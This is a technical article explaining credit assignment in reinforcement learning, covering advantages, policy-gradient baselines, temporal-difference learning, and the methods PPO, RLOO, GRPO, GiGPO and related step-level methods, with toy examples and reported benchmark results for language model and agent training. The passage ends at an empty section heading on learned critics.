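# Credit assignment methods from classical deep reinforcement learning and how well they transfer to language models

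## Credit assignment and how language model training poses it

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The problem is difficult because a reward can come long after the actions that led to it. A chess program might lose a sixty-move game because of move 23, but the result alone doesn't identify that move. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961 as sharing out the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collected later descriptions and found that researchers agree on the informal idea but much less on how to quantify it. They describe the problem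 as using limited experience to learn how much an action affects an outcome.

Classical deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks and was developed mostly on games and simulated robots, produced several techniques for credit assignment: temporal-difference learning, eligibility traces, return decomposition, hindsight credit assignment and counterfactual baselines. Language model training has made the problem pressing again. A model writes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), a checker verifies the final answer or runs a test suite, and the trainer must judge every token from a single number, usually 0 or 1. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) collects 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a new method. The most common training rule, however, gives every token of a response the same credit.

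### States, actions and advantages

The usual formal frame is the Markov decision process. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ and moves to a new state, which depends only on sₜ and aₜ. The agent's policy π gives each action a in state s a probability π(a | s). The return from step t is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode, and many settings shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1.

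Two averages of the return carry most of the theory. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent goes on following π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Since V is the average of Q weighted by the policy's action probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weights.

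Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, map these terms onto text, and the fit is close.

| General term | For a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prefix: the prompt plus all tokens written so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Transition | Appending the token to the prefix |
| Episode | One rollout, a complete sampled response |
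| Reward | A verifiable reward after the last token, nothing before |

Appending a token involves no chance, and every response ends, so Shen and colleagues set γ to 1 and discount nothing. With a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, the value of a prefix is then simply the probability that the current policy, continuing from there, finishes with a correct answer. The action value of a token is the value of the prefix one token longer. So the advantage of a token reduces to

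A(prefix, token) = V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)

which is the change that the token makes in the chance of success. Add these changes along a rollout and the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value of the prompt. Exact credit therefore divides up a fixed total.

This framing fits agents less well, meaning models that run commands, open web pages or edit files over many turns. Zhang describes this case as a partially observed process in which the action is the model's whole response at one turn. The environment's replies are partly random, and the model sees only some of the environment's state. Tool output enters the prefix but receives no credit, because the policy did not choose it. Its arrival can still change the chance of success sharply, as when a network request times out. The advantages of the model's tokens then no longer add up to the reward minus the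 value of the prompt, and the difference is due to the environment.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected reward J(θ), which is the sum over all possible rollouts y of p(y) · R(y), where p(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. The reward of a given text does not depend on θ, so only p(y) matters for the gradient:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y), summed over all y

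Nobody can compute a sum over all possible responses. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns it into an average that sampling can estimate. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and appending tokens adds no further term, which gives

∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

Ronald Williams's REINFORCE estimator samples rollouts, finds for each token the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely, multiplies it by the reward R, and averages the results. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the general version for any Markov decision process, with Q(s, a) in place of R. Their formula is practical to estimate from samples because it has no term for the effect of a policy change on which states the agent visits. They also remarked that REINFORCE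 learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had received little attention, though it has since received more in language model training.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first improvement on REINFORCE is to drop the rewards that came before each action, since the action cannot have caused them. When the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to drop, so every token has the same return R. Any difference in credit between tokens then has to come from a baseline or an estimate of Q.

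A baseline is a number b that the trainer subtracts from the reward. It leaves the expected update unchanged as long as b is independent of the current token given the prefix. To prove this, fix the prefix s. Independence lets the expectation split:

E[ b · ∇log π(y | s) ] = E[ b ] · E[ ∇log π(y | s) ]

The second factor is Σ π(y | s) ∇log π(y | s) over all possible next tokens y. By the same identity as before, this equals Σ ∇π(y | s), which is the gradient of Σ π(y | s). The probabilities sum to 1 for every θ, so the gradient is zero, and so is the product. It remains zero after averaging over prefixes and summing over positions.

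The baseline may differ from position to position, and it may depend on the prefix, on other rollouts for the same prompt, or on a learned model's prediction from the prefix. It may not depend on anything the current token influenced, including later tokens in the same rollout. Within those limits, the choice of baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, though the effect can be large. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, failed rollouts produce no update, and successful ones raise the probability of every token they contain. Sutton and colleagues recommend using the best available approximation of V(s), which makes the quantity multiplying each token's gradient an estimate of that token's advantage.

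### A three-token example

A toy problem shows the effect in numbers. The model writes three tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second is a formatting token, c or d, also with probability 0.5 each, and doesn't affect the answer or the reward. The third is the answer, which is right with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

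The value of the prompt is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. After A, the value rises to 0.8, and it stays there after the formatting token. A right answer then takes it to 1 and a wrong one to 0. The change in value at each token is that token's exact advantage. Outcome-only credit instead subtracts the average reward of 0.5 from the final reward and assigns the result to all three tokens.

| Rollout | Probability | Outcome-only credit, every token | Advantage of token 1 | Advantage of token 2 | Advantage of token 3 |
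|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, c, right | 0.20 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| A, c, wrong | 0.05 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| B, c, right | 0.05 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.8 |
| B, c, wrong | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

The rollouts with d in the middle look the same. In the second row, outcome-only credit penalizes A, the better first token, for a later mistake. It also penalizes the formatting token, which did not cause the mistake.

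Outcome-only credit is still correct on average. Token A receives +0.5 in 80% of its rollouts and −0.5 in the other 20%, which averages to +0.3, its advantage. The formatting token's credit averages zero. At the third token, the two rules give different credit in every rollout. After A, outcome-only credit is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, while the other rule gives +0.2 and −0.8. The gap is 0.3 in both cases because the baselines are 0.5 and 0.8, and by the proof above it cancels in expectation.

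The two rules differ in how noisy their updates are. Suppose a single logit controls the odds of each choice. For the first token, the average update to the logit is 0.15 under both rules. Exact advantages give 0.15 in every rollout, while outcome-only updates vary around that average with a variance of 0.04. For the formatting token, the exact update is always zero, while outcome-only credit moves the logit up or down by 0.25 at random. For the third token, the average update is 0.16 under both rules, but exact advantages are noisier, with a variance of 0.058 against 0.014 for outcome-only credit, because the rare wrong answer combines a large credit with a large gradient. V(s) is therefore a good baseline, but not the least noisy one at every position. Over all three tokens, exact advantages cut the variance roughly in half.

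The independence condition is easy to break here too. Suppose the trainer subtracts the value of the prefix ending in the first token, 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, from that token's reward. The result then averages zero for both choices, so the model never learns to prefer A.

The advantage compares an action with what the policy would have done anyway, so it does not measure how much the action matters. If the policy already wrote A every time, the value of the prompt would be 0.8 and the advantage of A would be zero, although A would matter to the outcome as much as before.

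### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO so that a trainer could reuse each batch of samples for several updates. A frozen copy of the policy produces the samples, the trainer estimates an advantage Âₜ for every action, and the policy then moves for several passes over the data to increase the average of

min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

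where ρₜ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the frozen one, and the clip function holds that ratio between its two limits. A typical ε is 0.2. In the toy problem token A starts at probability 0.5 with an advantage of +0.3, and once its probability reaches 0.6 the ratio is 1.2 and the objective offers nothing for pushing further. Clipping mattered a good deal in the original setting. Over seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO scored 0.82 with ε at 0.2. The same objective with no clipping or penalty scored −0.39, largely because one task ended up far worse than random behaviour.

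PPO is a dense credit method by design because it uses a separate advantage for every token. It estimates these advantages with generalized advantage estimation, a formula that combines the actual reward with predictions from a critic, a learned model that predicts the value of each prefix. For language models, the critic is typically about as large as the policy itself. DeepSeek dropped the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), partly because of its size and partly because a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token.

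Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, questioned the token-level frame itself. If only complete responses earn a reward, they argued, the natural choice is to treat the whole response as a single action and the prompt as the only state. Their preferred method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), samples G responses to the same prompt and uses the other responses as the baseline for each one:

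Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ Rⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The other responses are independent samples, so the baseline meets the condition of the proof. The update multiplies Âᵢ by the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of the token gradients, so every token receives the same factor Âᵢ. In their tests, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The tasks were summarisation and dialogue, judged by a learned model of human preferences, so the result is only weak evidence about how the two methods compare on ten-thousand-token solutions graded by a 0/1 checker.

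GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, also samples a group and computes

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then sets the advantage of every token in response i to this one number and puts it into PPO's clipped objective. The ratio ρₜ still differs from token to token, so clipping can zero the gradient for some tokens and not others. *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that these differences do not depend on what any particular action contributed to the outcome.

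The two formulas are closer than they look. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate absorbs. Take a group of four with three right answers. RLOO credits each right answer with +1/3 and the wrong one with −1. Subtracting the mean gives +1/4 and −3/4, the same numbers times three quarters. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, turns them into +0.58 and −1.73. (In the A/B example the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO's credits would be +1 and −1. The table leaves the division out.)

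Dividing by the group's standard deviation is the step that changes what the training optimises. It gives more weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. On Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises these prompts' share of the update from 13.9% to 24.7%. It changes nothing within a rollout, since all tokens still share one number. In their exact formula, the GRPO update on one prompt is the average gradient of the right responses minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, so it compares only whole responses. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. At the common group size of eight, this happens to 44% of groups on Big-Math.

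Even when every token in a rollout gets equal credit, the rollout's length affects how much influence it has on training. The original GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias that may explain part of the growth in response length during training. Without the division, longer rollouts carry more weight. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes a success in 14 turns and a failure in 50 turns on the same task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Each attempt has one outcome, but a trainer that treats each turn as a separate training example gives the failure's outcome more than three times the weight of the success's.

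### How long the rollouts are

When DeepSeek first tried GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, it capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Zhang estimates that reasoning rollouts now run to about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and from 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of competition problems, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

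Agent runs are longer still, and Zhang gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Recent training set-ups allow runs in this range. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) trains coding agents with up to 200 turns and a context (the text a model can take in at once) of 131,072 tokens, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same turn limit with up to 256,000 tokens.

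These totals overstate the number of decisions that need credit, because much of an agent's context is tool output. *FC-SWE* (2026) counted the model's own tokens separately while training a small model to fix software. With GRPO, an attempt took about 60 tool-call turns, but the model wrote only 17,800 tokens. By that count, a software fix and a hard mathematics problem pose similarly sized credit problems, and the extra difficulty for agents comes more from the unpredictable environment than from the number of tokens. However, results from one small model under a 30-minute limit are weak evidence about other agents.

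Outcome-only credit gets noisier as the number of tokens grows, and the toy problem shows this exactly. Under the current policy, the value of a prefix changes by zero on average at each token. The changes at different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and their average squares add up to the variance of the final reward, which is at most 0.25 for a 0/1 reward. In the toy problem, the average squares for the first, second and third tokens are 0.09, 0 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25. Outcome-only credit has an average square of 0.25 at every token. Over 10,000 tokens that adds up to 2,500, compared with 0.25 for exact advantages. Using a similar but rougher argument, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one.

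Outcome-only credit trains strong reasoning models even at such lengths, partly because the update multiplies the credit by the token's gradient, which is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of the token. If the toy model wrote c with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, the noise on the formatting choice would fall from 0.0625 to about 0.0025. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that pretraining leaves most of the probability on a few tokens at each step, so most wrongly credited tokens barely change in probability. Zhang adds that a reasoning rollout contains few critical decisions relative to its length. Both points suggest that the number of open choices in a rollout matters more than the number of tokens.

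### Evidence, transport and update

Papers on this subject often change several things at once. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) helps separate them by distinguishing evidence, transport and update. The evidence is whatever indicates success or failure, such as a checker's verdict, a score for an intermediate step, or a critic's prediction errors. The transport is the rule that converts this evidence into credit for individual tokens. The update is everything that turns token credits into a parameter change, such as the probability ratios, the clipping and the penalties for drifting from a reference model.

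Shi and colleagues write transport as a matrix that multiplies a vector of evidence. In generalized advantage estimation, each entry of the matrix depends only on the distance between two tokens. GRPO has no such structure within a response because it copies one number to every position. A better checker improves the evidence without changing how it is copied, and a new clipping rule changes only the update. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that separating evidence, transport and update is a tool for analysis, and some algorithms change more than one of them.

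With perfect estimates, the classical techniques all target the advantages in the toy table, but they start from different quantities. A critic estimates the value as 0.5 before the first token and 0.8 after it, a difference of +0.3. Return decomposition trains a model to predict the final reward from a partial rollout and credits each token with the change in the prediction, which is again +0.3 for the first token if the predictions are right. Hindsight credit assignment uses the probability that the first token was A given that the answer was correct, which is 0.8, up from 0.5 beforehand. A counterfactual baseline compares the success rate after A, 0.8, with the average over the tokens the policy might have written, 0.5.

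Estimating any of these numbers takes extra computation when the rollout has thousands of tokens and nobody knows the success probabilities. A critic requires a second large model, and its errors bias the credit. The one-step estimate in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), for example, is unbiased only if the value function is exactly right. Sampling fresh continuations from a prefix and averaging their rewards avoids that bias, but the Monte Carlo method in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) uses 91% of all generated tokens for the continuations. The techniques therefore differ in what they must estimate, how much computation the estimate takes and what errors it introduces, and on text those differences determine which techniques are worth using.

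## Temporal-difference learning and why text gives it little to pool

The A/B example gave the success probabilities, but in practice a trainer has to estimate the value of a state from sampled episodes. Classical reinforcement learning has two basic ways to do this. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the returns that followed each visit to the state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, moves the estimate for a state towards the estimate for the state that came next. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, trace the method to Sutton's observation that successive predictions, updated as information comes in, should be consistent over time.

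The simplest version, TD(0), makes this update after every step:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [ rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

Here α is a small learning rate and the bracket is the TD error. A Monte Carlo update has the same form, with the full return in place of rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). Suppose the estimate for a prefix is 0.5, the estimate for the prefix one token longer is 0.8, and α is 0.1. TD(0) immediately raises the first estimate to 0.53. The Monte Carlo update waits for the checker, then moves the estimate to 0.55 or 0.45 depending on the result. Training one estimate on another like this is called bootstrapping, and any error in the 0.8 spreads to the estimates for earlier prefixes.

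Q-learning applies the idea to action values, with the best available next action in the target:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [ rₜ + maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Q-learning's target doesn't depend on the action the agent takes next, so it can learn a better policy than the one that generated its data. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard puzzle in which the shortest route to a goal runs along a cliff edge. Q-learning learns the route along the edge because its targets leave out the random exploratory steps that sometimes send the agent over. SARSA, a related method whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer, safer path.

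DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, depended on off-policy learning. It stored past transitions and trained on them repeatedly, which is useful when every new transition requires a step in a simulator or on a robot. But estimates can diverge when a method combines bootstrapping, a neural network and data from another policy.

### When trajectories meet

Cheikhi and Russo worked out why a guess about the next state's value should be a better target than the real outcome in the simplest setting, with a finite set of states, a table with one entry per state, and a large batch of independent episodes.

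Their example is a company that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors either leave or click through to a checkout page that all versions share, where a few of them buy. In an illustration with invented numbers, each version gets 1,000 visitors, a tenth of them click through, and one in twenty of those buys. The Monte Carlo estimate of a version's sale rate then depends on about five sales. TD multiplies the version's click rate, estimated from its own visitors, by the checkout page's conversion rate, estimated from all 10,000 people who reached it. Its mean squared error is about 18 times lower than Monte Carlo's.

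The general result uses a coupling coefficient, which is the share of all visits to a later state s′ that come after a visit to the starting state s. For any one web page and the checkout, it is 1/100. Cheikhi and Russo average this coefficient over s itself and the states that follow it, giving more weight to states that s often leads to and that add more randomness to the outcome. They call the average C(s) the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, and they prove that with enough data

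(mean squared error of TD) / (mean squared error of Monte Carlo) = C(s)

For the invented numbers above C(s) is about 0.055, hence the factor of 18. A value of 1 means that TD gains nothing.

They also simulated a layered chain, in which each episode visits one of five possible states in every layer and collects a noisy reward at every step. With 2,000 episodes of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error for the value of a starting state was about 5 times lower than Monte Carlo's, which is roughly what the theorem implies if each of the five starting states accounts for about a fifth of the visits to later states. For the difference in value between two starting states, which is what an advantage measures, TD's error was up to 100 times lower. Trajectories that reach a common state share one estimate for everything after it, so any error in that estimate cancels in the subtraction. Monte Carlo's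 error on the difference grew in proportion to the length of the chain, while TD's stayed constant.

Another simulation kept the trajectories separate until a chosen step out of 20. TD's gain was smaller the later they met, and when they met only at the end, the two methods produced identical estimates.

### Prefixes never meet again

Token-level text is that last case. Each prefix contains every token before it, so the states form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Any rollout that visits an extension of prefix s has already passed through s. The coupling coefficient is therefore 1 for every later state, C(s) is 1, and TD on a table of prefixes returns the Monte Carlo estimate. Cheikhi and Russo similarly note that the pooling disappears in the website example if the checkout state also records which page the visitor came from.

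In the A/B example, the prefixes A-c and A-d both have a true value of 0.8, because the formatting token has no effect. Suppose a trainer samples 25 rollouts through each, and 22 succeed after A-c and 18 after A-d, which is an ordinary fluctuation. The table records values of 0.88 and 0.72. TD averages them to estimate A's value at 0.80, the same as the Monte Carlo estimate from 40 successes in 50 rollouts. The table also credits c with +0.08 and d with −0.08, although the choice between them had no effect. A state that left out the formatting token would pool all 50 rollouts, but the trainer would have to know in advance that the token was irrelevant.

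TD also assumes the Markov property, meaning that the future depends only on the current state. Text satisfies this perfectly because each state contains the whole history, which is also what prevents pooling. The assumption could fail in the website example if some page versions attracted keener buyers. The shared checkout estimate would then be wrong for every version, and TD would be biased. Recording the whole history would remove this risk, but also the statistical gain from pooling.

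In classical RL, TD also lets an agent learn before the outcome is known, and this benefit partly carries over to language models. Yang and colleagues describe T-PPO, a variant of PPO that estimates advantages from unfinished responses, and report training speedups of up to 2.5 times. Before a response is scored, though, the only information about its outcome comes from a critic, so the benefit depends on how accurate the critic is.

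*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) builds the table of prefixes. Its method, TEMPO, merges the shared openings of the responses GRPO already samples into a tree, and values each prefix at the average reward of the responses that pass through it. A token's credit is the response's reward minus the group's mean, as in GRPO, plus the change in value at that token, all divided by the group's standard deviation. The value can change only at tokens where responses diverge. After a response's last split, no other response shares its prefixes, so their value is its own final reward. The token at that split therefore gets the credit or blame for the luck of every token after it.

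TEMPO nevertheless scored higher than GRPO and PPO in the reported tests on the MATH benchmark. Qwen3-1.7B reached 87.0% with TEMPO, 82.4% with GRPO and 81.6% with PPO, and Qwen3-4B reached 91.0%, 87.6% and 87.4%, respectively. The values in the tree are plain Monte Carlo averages, so pooling across different prefixes can't explain the gain. It more likely comes from the extra weight on tokens where responses diverge.

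### Whether a neural critic can do the pooling

The theorem covers tables of values, and nobody trains a language model with a table of every prefix. A neural critic would probably give A-c and A-d nearly the same value, because the texts differ by one formatting token. It might also give similar values to two solutions that have reached the same equation by different algebra, in which case the equation would act as a shared state, like the checkout page. Cheikhi and Russo leave this possibility open, and describe the choice between a detailed state and one that discards information as an unsolved trade-off.

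The objection is valid, but it supports critics in general more than TD. A network generalises across similar prefixes whether it is trained on final rewards or on its own later predictions, so a critic trained on Monte Carlo returns would also learn a common value for A-c and A-d. Bootstrapping helps only when the prediction at the next prefix, which other rollouts have informed, is a better target than the rollout's own result.

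Merging similar states can also introduce errors. Two derivations that differ by one minus sign look almost the same, but one can have a value near 1 and the other a value near 0. A critic that gives both the same value will be wrong about at least one of them. How much a critic gains from pooling therefore depends on how accurately it separates such cases.

### Repeated states in agent tasks

Pooling becomes possible again when a useful description of the state is smaller than the transcript. An agent in ALFWorld can enter the same room by several routes, and an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, can return to the same page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built GiGPO on this repetition. It works as follows:

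1. The trainer samples a group of eight episodes from the same task and starting state, and computes each episode's advantage as GRPO does.
2. It looks through all eight episodes for steps that began in an identical environment state and puts them in one group. Feng and colleagues call the repeated state an anchor state.
3. For each step in the group, it computes the discounted return, which with a single final reward is that reward times γ for every step that remained.
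4. It subtracts the group's average return, and may divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the step advantage.
5. It adds the step advantage to the episode advantage, with a weight of 1 in the experiments, and gives the sum to every token of the action.

Their WebShop illustration has two episodes that pass through the same results page. In the first, the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In the second, it clicks "next page" and eventually fails. All three clicks belong to one group. If γ is 0.95, and four steps remain after the wrong item click and two after the right one (figures chosen for illustration), the returns are 0.81 for the wrong item, 0.90 for the right item and 0 for "next page". Subtracting the average gives credits of +0.24, +0.33 and −0.57. The order is right, but the wrong click still gets positive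 credit because the agent recovered from it, and only the discount makes that credit lower than the right click's.

GiGPO gets only part of the benefit that TD would get from these repeated states. It uses the group average as a pooled estimate of the state's value, but compares that estimate with the return of a single episode, which contains all the luck of the later steps. A TD version would compare the pooled values of consecutive anchor states, so the later luck would average out.

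States repeated often in Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, groups with a single member stayed below 35% of the total throughout training. Early on, more than 20% of groups had ten or more members, because an untrained agent repeats invalid actions and walks in circles. By iteration 140 most groups had six to eight members, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that all eight episodes were behaving alike. Comparing members of a group then teaches less, because when they all have the same action, the differences in their credit come entirely from later events.

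GiGPO raised the 1.5B model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.1%, and on WebShop from 56.8% to 67.4%. The 7B model gained 12.6 and 9.1 points, respectively. GiGPO needed no additional rollouts, and its extra computation took about half a second in an iteration of about six minutes. The gain did not appear when Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on ALFWorld in *AdaStep*, where GRPO and GiGPO both reached 71.1%.

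These experiments also include PPO, whose critic could in principle use the recurring states. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, PPO scored 54.4% with the 1.5B model, far behind GRPO, and 80.4% with the 7B model, slightly ahead of GRPO's 77.6%. Wang and colleagues report 43.2% for PPO with the same 7B model. A 37-point gap for the same method, model and benchmark suggests that the result depends mostly on how each team set up its critic, so neither number is strong evidence about neural pooling.

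GiGPO depends on deciding when two states are the same. *TAPO* (2026) describes its groups as steps with the same environment observation, while *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a separate function that judges whether two states are equivalent in meaning. Matching on observations can bring back the biased checkout. One ALFWorld anchor state in *AdaStep* is a text placing the agent at a sink containing an apple, an egg and a lettuce. The task is to put a cooled pot on a stove, but the text does not show whether the agent has already cooled the pot, so episodes at different stages could share a group. When no state repeats, GiGPO falls back to GRPO. A coding agent that edits files in its own order will often be close to that case.

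### Noise in small groups

With eight episodes, some actions at an anchor state appear only once. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld state where seven episodes took action A and six of them succeeded, while one episode took action B and also succeeded. Without discounting, the group's average return is 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.33. GiGPO gives B a step credit of +0.38. The six successful uses of A get the same credit and the failed one gets −2.65, so A averages about −0.05. The update therefore favours B, which was tried once, over A, which succeeded six times out of seven. Li and colleagues found that the share of anchor states with this kind of imbalance rose from 9% to 28% during training, because a better policy concentrates on one action and tries the others only occasionally.

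Their correction, evidence-calibrated policy optimization (ECPO), has two parts. It groups the steps by action and pulls each action's average return towards the anchor's overall average, more strongly when the action has few samples:

corrected average = (n · action average + κ · anchor average) / (n + κ)

where n is the number of times the action occurred and κ is 2. It then multiplies the step credit by a gate, which is close to the share of the variation in returns that lies between actions rather than within them.

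In the example, shrinkage moves B's estimate from 1.00 to 0.92 and leaves A's at about 0.86. ECPO then divides by the spread between the two estimates, which is now tiny, so B's credit comes out at +1.34, higher than under GiGPO. The gate cuts that credit to about +0.03, because only 2% of the variation in returns lies between the two actions. This calculation omits some validity thresholds that ECPO also applies. Shrinkage and the gate both helped on ALFWorld. The 1.5B model rose from 87.5% with GiGPO to 89.8% with shrinkage alone, 89.6% with the gate alone and 92.7% with both, although one of the six task types fell by ten points. With the 7B model, the gains were only 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop, the latter within the spread between random seeds.

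*AdaStep* derives a similar gate from first principles. Wang and colleagues ask which weight w brings the noisy step advantage closest, on average over actions, to the true one. Minimising the squared error gives

w = (variance of the action values at this state) / (total variance of the returns from this state)

The weight is 1 when the choice of action explains all the differences in return and 0 when later events explain them all. The derivation assumes that the returns in a group are independent. An episode that visits the same state twice breaks that assumption because both visits end in the same outcome.

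Two cases in *AdaStep* show how large the errors can be. In WebShop, two agents correctly clicked the same product option, but one finished in 8 steps and the other wandered before succeeding at step 23. Discounting therefore gave the click a credit of +3.33 in the shorter episode and −1.51 in the longer one. *AdaStep* changed these to +1.07 and +0.35. In an ALFWorld task that required cooling a pot, four episodes cleaned the pot at the sink, which did not help cool it. The one episode that later succeeded received +4.13 for cleaning, which *AdaStep* cut to +0.86.

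With the 7B model, *AdaStep* raised GiGPO's success rate from 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop, but by only half a point on ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science tasks. Wang and colleagues also computed reference advantages from held-out samples for 3,666 WebShop groups, and *AdaStep*'s credits were closer to them than GiGPO's were. This is more direct evidence than the success rates that the credit improved.

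The two corrections treat Li and colleagues' lucky action differently. *AdaStep* estimates its weight only when each action has at least two observed returns. B has only one, so the group gets a default weight of 1 and B keeps its full credit. Wang and colleagues also tried a default of 0, which scored 92.2% on ALFWorld, against 97.6% for a default of 1. Credit from a single sample seems noisy but useful on average, even if it is misleading at particular states.

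### Language models trained by value learning

Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models uses Monte Carlo credit assignment. Besides the critic's size and the single final reward, they point to the ease of sampling many responses from the same prompt as a reason, since the extra computation can replace a learned value. A few methods do learn action values, but they differ widely in what they bootstrap from.

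ILQL (implicit language Q-learning) learns from a fixed collection of text. It bootstraps its value estimate for each token from the next prefix, using conservative targets so that the values do not depend on tokens missing from the data. The language model's weights stay frozen, and during generation the learned values shift its token probabilities towards higher reward. Yang and colleagues list ILQL among methods that are more sample-efficient and train more stably than policy-gradient methods.

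ArCHer bootstraps over turns instead of tokens. Its critic learns the value of an interaction at each turn by bootstrapping from the next turn, and the model uses that critic to learn which tokens to generate within a turn. Feng and colleagues report that an ALFWorld episode can run to more than 20,000 tokens but at most 50 steps, so a final reward has to propagate back through far fewer value estimates. They object to the overhead of ArCHer's additional value networks.

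Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, avoid the separate network by reading values out of the model itself. Their method, TBRM, trains for reward minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model. Under that objective the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, can serve as action values. The value of a prefix is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the action value of a token is that prefix value plus the token's log-probability. The classical approach would square the mismatch between neighbouring estimates at every token. With no reward until the end, Yuan and colleagues found this unsuitable, so they add up the mismatches over the response and square the total. In the sum, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

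V(prompt) + log( π(response) / π_ref(response) ) − R/β

The values of intermediate prefixes drop out, so the only learned value TBRM uses is the prompt's. The gradient of the squared total multiplies every token's log-probability gradient by the same number, so TBRM amounts to outcome-only credit with a learned baseline.

TBRM still performed well. Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 1.3 points over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, and better results than PPO with 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. It needs only one rollout per prompt because the learned prompt value replaces GRPO's group average. It can also learn from another policy's rollouts, but it does not assign finer credit.

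*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) describes TBRM as turning a final reward into dense token-level supervision, but the only value in its formula is the prompt's. Li trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, and subtracted from each response's total mismatch the average over the other responses to the same prompt. This change, which compares whole responses as RLOO does, raised accuracy during training from 0.61 to 0.73, but single-attempt accuracy at test time rose only from 0.55 to 0.56.

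## Learned critics in language model training

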